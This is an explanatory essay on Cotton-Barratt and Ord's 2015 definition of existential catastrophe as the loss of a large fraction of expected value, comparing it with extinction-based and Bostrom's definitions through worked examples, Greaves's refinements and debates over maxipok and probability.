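# Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definitions of existential risk and existential hope

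## The two earlier definitions and the cases they mishandle

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, an event that would ruin humanity's whole future. An asteroid strike that wiped out all intelligent life on Earth is a standard example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, and later writers have applied it to nuclear war, engineered diseases, advanced artificial intelligence and worldwide tyranny.

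Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (January 2015) is a four-page technical report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on what should count as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord test two earlier definitions, one based on extinction and a broader one of Bostrom's, against imaginary tyrannies, and propose a replacement.

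Existential catastrophe has to be defined before existential risk, because nobody can work out which risks are existential, or how large they are, without knowing what the risk is a risk of. Writers often confuse the two. Convergence Analysis' post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites a paper that gives a one in ten thousand chance of a pandemic "causing an existential risk". Other researchers complained that this could mean a chance of extinction or only a chance of some risk of extinction, and every global pandemic carries at least some such risk.

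The boundary also matters because the stakes may be very large. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012, published in *Global Policy* in 2013), Bostrom estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future human lives. On that figure, cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom therefore suggested a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi dispute the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), but for anyone who follows it, the definition of existential catastrophe determines which outcomes to aim for.

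"In expectation" refers to expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. If civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of flourishing, worth 100 on some scale, and a 20 per cent chance of falling under a lasting tyranny, worth 10, the expected value of its future is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82. This figure is an average weighted by probability, so it changes when the probabilities change, even if the possible outcomes stay the same.

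### Extinction as the dividing line

The simplest approach draws the line at extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition (i) counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it causes "our descendants" to cease to exist. They like this definition because the division is natural and easy to understand, and because any acceptable definition has to include every extinction event. It also requires no theory of what is valuable. Cotton-Barratt granted that this was a point in its favour in a comment under the announcement of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* on the forum LessWrong.

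Cotton-Barratt and Ord worry that this definition leaves things out, and they offer Example A as an illustration. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, so there is no chance of escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years. Then a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades, and no humans survive.

If extinction is the test, the catastrophe in this story is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that the eruption was bad, but they think the worst of the damage came thousands of years earlier. The takeover was a lock-in, the entry into a state of civilisation that is extremely unlikely ever to be left. After it, something or other was going to finish humanity off sooner or later, and the volcano happened to get there first. (The choice of a volcano is not essential, which is just as well: volcanologists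 doubt that a single eruption could cause human extinction, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* (2025).)

Stopping the eruption would have prolonged the same regime by centuries, whereas stopping the takeover would have kept open every better future that humanity had before it. If the concept is meant to pick out what is most worth preventing, it should pick out the takeover.

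Could a more careful definition of extinction do better? Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of the possible definitions, tries to find the best one available. She starts from the bare formula that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and makes several repairs:

- Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. The catastrophe must therefore be *premature* extinction.
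- The boundary of the species has no importance in itself. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into something else, or gave way to genetically enhanced descendants or artificial intelligences, this need not be a catastrophe, provided the successors had the intelligence and sentience that made humans special.
- Location has no importance in itself either. Thriving settlements on other planets would make up for an uninhabitable Earth. The survival of some unrelated alien civilisation would not, because the loss of everything descended from Earth's life would be just as large in absolute terms.

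Greaves's revised wording is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Cotton-Barratt and Ord's phrase "our descendants" already partly makes the same allowance for humanity's successors.

That repair raises another problem, though. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the same month as Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, Torres (2015) imagines that the first human mind copied onto a computer belongs to a religious extremist. Its copies become superintelligent, destroy humanity, colonise the cosmos and live happily from then on. Because intelligent life from Earth survives and flourishes, the repaired definition does not count this as an existential catastrophe. Torres thinks any definition with that result must be wrong. On Greaves's impartial standard, the takeover need not be a catastrophe if the new beings are sentient and live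 well. They disagree about whether humanity's own line matters apart from the value that its replacements would create, and rewording the definition of extinction will not resolve that.

The repaired definition is still too narrow, because it leaves out catastrophes that could be about as bad as early extinction but don't cause it. Greaves gives three examples. In the first, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In the second, an oppressive regime takes permanent control of the world, and most people who live afterwards live badly. In the third, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction happen sooner.

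Another problem with using extinction as the standard is that some people do not think extinction would be so terrible. Greaves mentions theories on which it is less clear that failing to create future people is a loss, theories that give strong priority to reducing suffering, and the view that other animals would be better off without humans. Someone who holds one of these views may still consider a permanent worldwide dictatorship to be among the worst possible disasters, and will want a word for it.

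One could try to rescue the extinction definition by taking "humanity" to mean more than the human species. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, describes a virus that removes people's ability to reason. The species survives, but complex language, art and science disappear, and she suspects many would say that humanity had not survived. She considers a definition on which humanity consists of human achievements, abilities and flourishing instead of human beings. If humanity is defined this way, unrecovered collapse and permanent tyranny might count as extinctions. But the extinction definition would lose its main attraction, simplicity, because people would have to agree on which abilities and how much flourishing were enough.

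Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to keep the ordinary meaning of "extinction". They recommend using "extinction risk" wherever it will do, because everyone understands it, whereas "existential risk" is jargon. Convergence Analysis endorses the recommendation, as did a reader who commented on Cotton-Barratt's 2015 forum post about the report, *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, and who had at first taken "existential risk" for a concept in existentialism. Usage has not become much more consistent since. ÓhÉigeartaigh carefully distinguishes the terms but then uses them interchangeably, because his review deals only with scenarios that bear on extinction.

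### Bostrom's definition and the chance of escape

Bostrom had already widened the concept beyond extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord take their definition (ii) from his 2012 paper, where he calls a risk existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to a premature end, or could drastically and permanently destroy that life's "potential for desirable future development". Strictly speaking, this defines the risk and not the catastrophe, but a corresponding definition of the catastrophe follows easily from it.

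Bostrom's account also includes several of Greaves's repairs. He does not tie humanity to *Homo sapiens*, and he uses "premature" to mean before technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. If humanity realised a reasonably large part of its potential and then perished in the heat death of the universe, he would call that an existential success.

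The clause about potential covers disasters that people survive. Bostrom's examples include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. This is very close to Example A, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that his definition handles that case well. The takeover permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential, so it is the existential catastrophe, whatever kills the last survivors thousands of years later.

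In their Example B, a totalitarian regime again takes control of the Earth, but humanity has a slight chance of eventually escaping. Greaves uses a similar case and puts the chance at around 1 per cent. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom classed a much milder tyranny, a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as an "endurable" disaster because humanity could eventually recover. Recovery is also possible in Example B, but very unlikely, which raises the question of whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe.

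Suppose the answer is no, because the loss might not be permanent. Then the concept excludes an event that people have the same reasons to avoid as the events it includes. As a rough comparison on the scale used earlier, a takeover by an inescapable regime reduces expected value from 82 to 10, while one with a 1 per cent chance of escape to a flourishing future reduces it to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. Anyone who would make great sacrifices to prevent the first should make almost equally great ones to prevent the second. Torres objects to the word "permanent" on similar grounds, because it would exclude a disaster that crippled civilisation for millions or even billions of years before it eventually recovered.

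Suppose instead that the takeover does count as an existential catastrophe, because it permanently destroys humanity's potential. There is still a slight chance that humanity escapes and recovers fully. If that happens, the potential that was supposedly destroyed for good has been restored, a result Cotton-Barratt and Ord call "very odd".

Bostrom could reply that whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on what happens afterwards. He says that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed". Similarly, the takeover in Example B would be an existential catastrophe unless somebody eventually escapes. Greaves considers a definition of this kind, under which the takeover in her 1 per cent case has about a 99 per cent probability of being an existential catastrophe. This is consistent, and it largely answers the first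 half of the dilemma, since efforts to prevent the takeover would still count as reducing existential risk. But people living under the regime could not be certain whether an existential catastrophe had happened to them. This seems to me a real problem but not a decisive one, since historians also often have to wait to learn what an event amounted to.

In his later book *The Precipice* (2020), which Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He explicitly includes cases in which "some remote chance of recovery" remains, but leaves vague how remote the chance must be. Example B clearly counts as an existential catastrophe under this definition, though it is still odd to say that humanity's potential was destroyed if humanity goes on to fulfil it.

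Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that all the definitions often agree on whether something is an existential risk, and that there are good reasons to keep things simple. An asteroid impact that killed everyone next year would qualify under any of them. The definitions differ in more unusual scenarios, where they think a better definition can help people think clearly.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that Example B is hard to classify because "potential isn't binary". The takeover curtails humanity's potential without eliminating it, and Bostrom's wording doesn't make clear how to treat a very large but incomplete loss. "Potential" can also be understood in several ways, some of which leave more room for degrees than others. Cotton-Barratt and Ord drop the word and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

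## The definition by lost expected value, worked through

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's own definition (iii) requires the loss of "a large fraction" of expected value, without specifying how large. This wording comes from the copy on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, but readers in 2015 seem to have had a slightly different text. Several commenters on the LessWrong announcement of the report quoted the definition as the loss of "most expected value", which means more than half. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, used the same phrase in his blog post *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*. They are unlikely to have all made the same copying error, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord probably revised the sentence after its first release, though they don't mention a change in the report.

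In Example B, a regime takes over and humanity has only a slight chance of escaping it. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 1 per cent. If we ignore all other dangers, expected value is 100 before the takeover and 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1 afterwards. The takeover destroys 99 per cent of expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe under this definition, even if humanity later escapes.

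Now suppose the regime finds the escape route and closes it. Expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe, even though only one point is lost, because they measure each loss against what remained just before it. That makes sense for people living under the regime, who have nothing more valuable to do than keep the route open. But it makes the label a poor guide to the absolute size of a loss. A fall from 100 to 98 in a free world's expected value would be twice as large, and nobody would call it an existential catastrophe.

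The second catastrophe also depends on a future under the regime being worth almost nothing. If that future is worth 10, the takeover leaves an expected value of 10.9, and closing the route reduces this to 10. The loss is about 8 per cent, which is not a large fraction. With a 1 per cent chance of escape and a threshold of one half, closing the route is a catastrophe only if the regime's future is worth less than about 1 per cent of a free one.

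### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose instead that the chance of escape is 40 per cent. The takeover then cuts expected value from 100 to 40, a loss of 60 per cent. Greaves suggests 90 per cent as the cut-off for a large fraction but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable, and the takeover is an existential catastrophe only on the lower figure. She doesn't see this as a defect, because the concept is itself vague and a definition should be vague in the same places. That vagueness is fine for most conversations, but anyone estimating the probability of existential catastrophe this century will have to pick a number.

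Losses that add up pose a harder problem. Suppose ten events each destroy 30 per cent of the expected value that remains. If the expected value starts at 100, it falls to 70 after the first event, 49 after the second, and about 2.8 (100 × 0.7^10) after the tenth. Humanity has then lost about 97 per cent of its expected value, although no single event passed even the 50 per cent cut-off.

| Event | Expected value before | After | Share lost | Over 50%? | Over 90%? |
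|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, 1% chance of escape | 100 | 1 | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| Escape route closes | 1 | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover, 40% chance of escape | 100 | 40 | 60% | Yes | No |
| First of ten losses | 100 | 70 | 30% | No | No |
| All ten losses together | 100 | 2.8 | 97% | Yes | Yes |

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause roughly this kind of process, with smaller harms gradually weakening institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock caused an irreversible collapse. If most of the expected value had already been lost by then, definition (iii) would pick out the final shock, because it destroyed all the value that remained. This is uncomfortably close to Example A, where the extinction definition picked out the volcano but not the earlier takeover.

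One could avoid this by treating the whole series as a single event. One of Greaves's formulations makes this easy, because it depends on whether a large fraction of expected value disappeared between two dates. But a slow decline over several centuries would then be an existential catastrophe too. Ord would probably resist this, because in a passage of *The Precipice* that Kasirzadeh quotes, he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only when taken together.

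### A fraction of what?

The size of a fractional loss depends on what counts as zero value. Suppose a distant alien civilisation, which humans will never meet, contributes 900 to the value of the universe. The takeover in Example B then reduces the total from 1,000 to 901, a loss of less than 10 per cent, although the aliens make no difference to humanity's situation. Greaves therefore adds the words "of the future of humanity" to the definition. She defines the value of that future as the amount the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This includes effects on other animals but excludes the aliens' value, which would remain after human extinction. Stipulating that the extinction is painless excludes the suffering of the dying.

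An event is then an existential catastrophe if it lowers expected value by more than a certain fraction of what immediate, painless extinction would lower it by. In symbols, C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where E is expected value without the event, E(C) is expected value given the event, E(X) is expected value given immediate painless extinction, and α is the cut-off, such as 0.5 or 0.9. (Greaves gives several versions of this inequality, which differ in where the probabilities come from.) In the example with the aliens, the left side is 1,000 − 901 = 99. The benchmark is 1,000 − 900 = 100, so the takeover passes both cut-offs, as it should.

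The inequality also allows for outcomes worse than extinction. If life under an inescapable regime is so miserable that the future is worth −50, the regime's takeover reduces expected value from 100 to −50. The loss is 150, or one and a half times the benchmark.

This assumes that extinction would be very bad, which, as Greaves points out, some theories of value deny. If extinction would reduce expected value by only 2 points, then with α at 0.5, any loss of more than 1 point would be an existential catastrophe. If extinction would be an improvement, the inequality counts harmless and even some beneficial events as existential catastrophes. Suppose humanity's future is worth −50 and extinction 0. The right side is then 0.5 × (−50) = −25. An event that changes nothing satisfies the condition because its loss of 0 is greater than −25, and so does an event that makes the future 20 points better,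 because its loss is −20.

People who think extinction would not be bad need a different benchmark. Greaves leaves open what it should be, since that depends on why they think so. If the reason is the harm humans do to other animals, for example, she suggests using only the intrinsic value of the human lives that extinction would prevent.

People who agree that extinction would be terrible may still disagree about how good the future looks now. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that a definition based on expected value has to include premises about this. Suppose two people agree that a regime's takeover would leave humanity with an expected value of 10. An optimist who puts the current figure at 82 thinks the takeover would destroy 88 per cent of it, while a pessimist who puts it at 15 thinks the loss would be only a third. They therefore disagree about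 whether the takeover would be an existential catastrophe.

A reader in the 2015 thread worried that a small chance of something enormously valuable could make up most of the expected value. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of settling the galaxy, worth 10,000, and a 98 per cent chance of a good future on Earth, worth 100. The expected value is 200 + 98 = 298. An event that ruled out space settlement would reduce it to 100, a loss of about two thirds, even if everyone on Earth lived just as well as before. The reader was not sure this deserved to be called a catastrophe. Another participant replied that this was the kind of case Bostrom had in mind, and that getting stuck on a trajectory without further progress should count as a catastrophe even if billions of people lead good lives. How convincing that reply is depends on how much weight one gives to people who would otherwise have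 lived.

In more extreme cases, there may be no expected value to take a fraction of. Sandberg points out that expected value can be infinite or undefined if value has no upper limit and very high values are not improbable enough. He suggests comparing the whole probability distributions instead. If an event lowers the chance of reaching some levels of value and doesn't raise the chance of reaching any other, it has made things worse, even when neither distribution has an average. This method ranks the distributions but doesn't measure the size of the loss, which "a large fraction" requires. Greaves's version also lets people who reject expected value as a guide to decisions substitute whatever measure of uncertain prospects they prefer.

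### Losses that do not last

Definition (iii) also drops Bostrom's requirement that the damage be permanent. Greaves tests this with a case she calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering". A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century, more than are expected to live after 2200, and all of them live in unrelieved torture. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200.

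If the suffering is great enough, the sadist's act lowers expected value as much as extinction would, so it is an existential catastrophe under definition (iii). Greaves thinks one might want to exclude this case. It is unrealistic, and the disasters that people in the field worry about would lower the value of humanity's whole future. Adding a permanence condition would focus attention on those disasters.

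Whether the loss in this case is permanent depends on the date from which value is counted. If the future would have been worth 100 and the torture contributes −100, the future from the 2020s onwards is now worth 0, and it will always be true that the sadist destroyed its value. But nothing is missing from the value of the future from 2201 onwards. Greaves notes that only the second way of counting excludes the case. The condition would have to be that a large fraction of the expected value of the future is lost from every later date onwards.

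This does not bring back the problem with Example B if we judge the condition by the probabilities at the time of the takeover. At that point humanity's prospects are poor for every later date, despite a slight chance of escape. If the condition depended on what actually happened later, an escape would again mean that there had been no catastrophe. Whether to add the condition depends on what the concept is for. The condition makes the concept more informative about likely disasters, but it excludes an event that, by assumption, is as bad as extinction.

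### The objection to "value"

Several readers in 2015 objected to the word "value". One called it "opaque, slippery" and complained that the definition depended entirely on it. Another thought the two earlier definitions did not rely on a particular moral theory, but the new one seemed to depend on utilitarianism or something close to it.

Cotton-Barratt replied that "value" meant whatever we care about and want in the world, and played the same role as "desirable" in Bostrom's phrase "desirable future development". He said that what counts as an existential catastrophe depends on one's moral framework, which seemed appropriate to him, but that the definition was not tied to any specific framework. A critic answered that people with different frameworks could then disagree about whether an event is a catastrophe. For example, some believers in the Rapture might welcome a new world war.

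Cotton-Barratt is right that the definition doesn't presuppose utilitarianism. Someone who cares about knowledge, justice or natural beauty can include them in the value of a future. It does presuppose that whole futures can be compared on a numerical scale, an assumption Bostrom's wording makes less openly. The critic is also right that people with different values may reach different verdicts, though it is less clear that this is a fault. Greaves observes that people who disagree about values must disagree either about which events are existential catastrophes or about how bad those catastrophes would be. Neither is clearly better for discussion. Cotton-Barratt and Ord later suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have some advantages. She was not persuaded, but she thinks some descriptive content can help people focus on the most important cases.

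### Losses below the cut-off

Any cut-off leaves some losses just below it. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi argue that these losses can matter more than the catastrophes. They argue against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an outcome without existential catastrophe, and they use Bostrom's definition, not Cotton-Barratt and Ord's.

They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which one simply wastes the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Treating a catastrophe as worth zero, the value the action adds is

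(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first product is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. Suppose a future in which humanity survives without the world government is worth 100. The government's existential impact is then (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Together these come to −4, so following maxipok would mean choosing the world government even though it lowers expected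 value from 99 to 95.

Switching to definition (iii) would not help, because the world government destroys only about 4 per cent of expected value. MacAskill and Assadi propose paying attention to a wider class of "grand challenges", where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent, a much lower threshold than either of Greaves's cut-offs. Definition (iii) requires an estimate of expected value, so anyone able to apply it could in principle skip the cut-off and compare the options directly. But in practice a loss of 90 per cent may be much easier to recognise than one of 4 per cent.

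Combining maxipok with definition (iii) would create a new problem, because maxipok requires a way to sort outcomes and definition (iii) sorts events. The future that suffers ten losses of 30 per cent contains no existential catastrophe under this definition, so it would count as an "OK outcome" even though almost none of its value is left. A future in which humanity falls under the regime and then escapes would not count as OK, however well it ended.

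MacAskill and Assadi think the main defence of maxipok is a claim they call Dichotomy. It says that possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and that nothing we do can put the future anywhere else. If so, improving the future amounts to moving probability from the bad cluster to the good one. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. They consider three arguments for Dichotomy:

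- Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually converge on a near-best one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid learning it.
- Value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would approach. They answer that badness probably has no corresponding lower limit, so there could still be a wide range of bad futures.
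- The best uses of resources might be over a thousand times better than almost all other likely uses, so that any future without them is comparatively worthless. They are agnostic about this one.

They add that different groups might divide the resources of space. If some groups used their share very well and others badly, the total could fall anywhere between the two clusters.

Dichotomous outcomes would still not settle where to put the cut-off in definition (iii). The takeover with a 40 per cent chance of escape has only two possible outcomes, worth 100 and 0, but whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether the cut-off is 50 or 90 per cent. Expected value can fall anywhere between the values of the two outcomes, depending on their probabilities.

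In comments on *Against Maxipok* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt objected to calling maxipok false. He said it is a heuristic, so it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might have adopted. He argued that one failure does not show that it should be abandoned, and he wanted practical guidance for finding something better. He also thought MacAskill and Assadi had chosen an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy. As a weaker form, he suggested that most lock-ins that predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes leave it with less than 10 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had, which would make them existential catastrophes themselves, even on Greaves's stricter cut-off.

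If he is right, cases like the world government are exceptions, and a cut-off misses little. He presented this as an intuition, but his earlier post *Beyond Maxipok* gives a reason for it. Getting close to the best possible future requires many correct decisions, which are very unlikely to happen by chance. Great futures will therefore have a process that systematically makes good decisions, and such a process will probably get nearly everything right. Most other futures will be worth little by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi's dictator is consistent with this argument, since a dictator who does not care about the good would produce one of the poor futures. A counterexample would be a future that gets many important things wrong and still achieves, say, half of what was possible.

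Cotton-Barratt accepts that there could be some futures of this kind. He grants MacAskill and Assadi's point that the universe could be split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. If the first civilisation would otherwise have had everything, the split loses half the value, which is the lower of Greaves's two cut-offs.

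## Which probabilities the definition needs, and whether "potential" avoids them

Expected value depends on probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition gives strange results if those probabilities are whatever people believe. Suppose astronomers discover a comet heading for the Earth. Until then, everyone had put the chance of such an impact at about one in a million, and humanity's future had an expected value of almost 100. The chance of extinction now appears to be 95 per cent, so the expected value falls to 5. That loss exceeds even Greaves's stricter cut-off of 90 per cent, so the discovery is an existential catastrophe under the definition. But the comet was already on its way, and humanity can deflect it only if somebody sees it.

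Readers on LessWrong noticed this problem when Cotton-Barratt announced the report in 2015. One wrote that the definition seemed to imply that people should keep expected value high by "avoiding looking into existential risks".

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had tried to prevent this by specifying, in a single sentence, that they meant objective probabilities, which do not depend on what any particular person knows or believes. The comet was objectively likely to hit the Earth before anyone saw it, so the discovery destroys nothing. Cotton-Barratt confirmed in the thread that this was why they had specified objective probabilities, although they had deliberately left value subjective.

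Another reader asked where objective probabilities come from. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* explains one familiar answer, which ties them to frequencies. That helps with asteroid impacts, which have happened many times, but there has never been a worldwide dictatorship. Cotton-Barratt said that he and Ord did not want to tie their definition to any one account, because the question is difficult and already has a large literature. He tentatively thought that an objective probability is something like an average of the probabilities that many hypothetical observers would assign.

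The reader called this garbage in, garbage out, because averaging the opinions of imaginary people does not make them objective. Cotton-Barratt admitted that he would need an objective way to weight the possible observers and had not worked one out. He suggested that for this purpose people could forget the word "objective" and imagine an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed.

That is easier to apply, but it leaves open how much the observer knows. An observer who has never heard of the comet will be as surprised as everyone else, and the bad-news problem returns. At the other extreme, if the world is deterministic, an observer who knows everything will give a probability of 1 to whatever is going to happen, so no event will ever change expected value.

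Another suggestion in the thread was to judge past expected values by the information we have now. With hindsight, expected value was already 5 on the day before the astronomers found the comet. This gives the right answer for the comet, but in Example B, where there is a slight chance of escaping the regime, a later escape would again mean that the takeover had never been a catastrophe.

### A regime that is secretly permanent

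Greaves tests several kinds of probability on a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people, who organise a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner core knows this. Greaves's intuition is that if the public later finds out, they are only learning of a catastrophe that happened at the takeover.

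Suppose the regime has a 20 per cent chance of being permanent, given the public's evidence. If a future after liberation is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0, the expected value on that evidence is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

The 20 per cent is an evidential probability, which is how likely something is given the evidence a particular person has at a particular time. Greaves assumes that there is a fact about what the evidence supports, even if people find it hard to work out. This is different from how confident someone feels. If a bad day makes someone despair about the future of humanity, no existential catastrophe has taken place. But evidential probabilities still vary between people who have different evidence. For a member of the inner core, for example, expected value has been 0 since the takeover.

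If we defined a catastrophe as a sudden fall in expected value, following people's evidential probabilities over time, we would wrongly count the discovery as a catastrophe and leave out extinction, which leaves nobody whose evidence could change. Greaves instead takes the probabilities at one time and asks what they become if we suppose that the event happens, using either conditioning or imaging.

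Conditioning on an event removes every possibility in which it does not happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose there are 100 equally likely possibilities, and the regime is permanent in 20 of them. Compelling evidence that it is permanent comes to light in 10 of those 20 and in none of the other 80. Conditioning on this discovery leaves only those 10 possibilities. The regime is permanent in all of them, so expected value is 0, and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

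Greaves thinks one could accept this result, because it need not lead anyone to waste resources. Plausibly, nobody can make the bad discovery less likely without also making good news less likely. In the example, an investigation certain to settle the question has a 20 per cent chance of lowering expected value to 0 and an 80 per cent chance of raising it to 100. The average is still 80, so avoiding the investigation would not raise expected value.

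That reply works for people who maximise expected value, but less well for those who follow Bostrom's maxipok rule, under which all that matters is whether an existential catastrophe happens. If the discovery is itself a catastrophe, investigating creates a 20 per cent chance of one, and the possible good news does not count in its favour, so they would have a reason not to investigate.

Counterfactual imaging instead keeps all 100 possibilities and changes each one just enough to make the event happen, without changing anything earlier. In our example, evidence of permanence appears in all 100. Since evidence can't make a regime permanent, the regime is still permanent in only 20, and in the other 80 the evidence is misleading. Expected value stays at 80, so by this method the discovery is not a catastrophe.

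Imaging considers only what an event would bring about. Greaves calls it backtracking to infer that the regime would probably be permanent if such evidence came to light, because this reasons from the evidence back to what must have caused it.

Philosophers know this distinction from Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second box contains a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it contains the million but doesn't cause the money to be there, so conditioning favours taking only that box, while imaging favours taking both. In 2015, one of the LessWrong readers said that the bad-news problem sounded like evidential decision theory, which evaluates actions by conditioning.

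Another approach uses objective chances and tracks how they change over time. In Secret lock-in, the chance of liberation falls to almost nothing when the regime takes over, whatever anyone believes, so the discovery can't lower it further.

To compare the three approaches, suppose that expected value was 100 before the takeover and that, on the evidence at that time, such a regime also had a 20 per cent chance of being permanent.

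| Approach | Expected value at the takeover | Expected value at the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 100 → 80 | 80 → 0 |
| Imaging | 100 → 80 | 80 → 80 |
| Objective chances | 100 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

### What each approach costs

On these figures, the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe under imaging, but neither does the takeover, since a loss of 20 per cent is below both of Greaves's cut-offs. The takeover does count if we describe it more fully. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over and can never be removed" makes it certain that the regime is permanent, so expected value falls to 0. Greaves probably intends this kind of description, because she says that a dictatorship that is in fact permanent should count even if people always expect to recover.

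The public can discover that the regime is permanent only if it is permanent, so imaging on that discovery would also make permanence certain, and the discovery would again be a catastrophe. To get the result Greaves wants, the event has to be that the public receives compelling evidence of permanence, which could be misleading.

Catastrophes that people already know about are a problem for both imaging and conditioning. Greaves imagines that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and that everyone has known this since. By 2023 the takeover has a probability of 1, so supposing that it happened changes nothing. There is then no loss of expected value, and the takeover does not count as a catastrophe under the definition when measured from 2023.

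Her most direct answer is to use the evidence people had before the takeover, and say that the takeover was an existential catastrophe relative to that time. She adds that theories of scientific evidence have a similar problem. If learning a fact supports a theory by raising the theory's probability, a fact that scientists already know for certain can't support any theory, though in practice it often seems to. She expects any good solution to that problem to work for past catastrophes too.

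Objective chances avoid this difficulty, but one must decide which kind to use. The chances in fundamental physics are unsuitable, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a chance of 1. Greaves turns instead to chances based on less detailed descriptions of the world. People say that a fair coin has a one in two chance of landing heads, even though a complete physical description might settle the result in advance. Similarly, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and this could be true even in a deterministic world.

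But there are many such descriptions, including those of biology, psychology and the social sciences, and they may give different chances. A political scientist who considered only the regime's institutions and the strength of the resistance might give liberation a good chance, while someone who also considered the regime's technology would give it almost none. Greaves suggests that one level of description might turn out to be the right one, or that an event might be a catastrophe relative to some levels and not others, but either idea would need further work.

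If the probabilities are chances, the definition can give a catastrophe a surprising date. Suppose a comet has been on an unavoidable collision course for centuries. Even on an ordinary, large-scale description, the chance of impact was already close to 1, so expected value was close to 0 long before the comet arrived. The impact kills everyone but hardly lowers expected value. If humanity could once have deflected the comet, the catastrophe happened when it lost that ability. Ord similarly dates slow disasters such as climate change from "the point of no return", in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes. But if humanity never had the ability to deflect the comet, no catastrophe happened at any point in human history. Imaging handles this case better. On the evidence available before anyone saw the comet, expected value falls from almost 100 to 0 when we suppose that it hits.

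Greaves tentatively prefers evidential probabilities with imaging, because objective chances require choosing a level of description, which she finds too complicated. She accepts that people who mind the complication less, or who worry more about old catastrophes, could reasonably choose objective chances. Her final definition also requires the loss of expected value to be permanent.

### The return to "potential"

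After his report with Cotton-Barratt, Ord went back to defining existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential in *The Precipice* (2020). This wording seems to avoid the bad-news problem, because astronomers don't reduce humanity's potential by finding a comet. Potential can also disappear without anyone noticing, as in some of Ord's dystopias that Convergence Analysis lists. In one, people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising that the machines are much less valuable.

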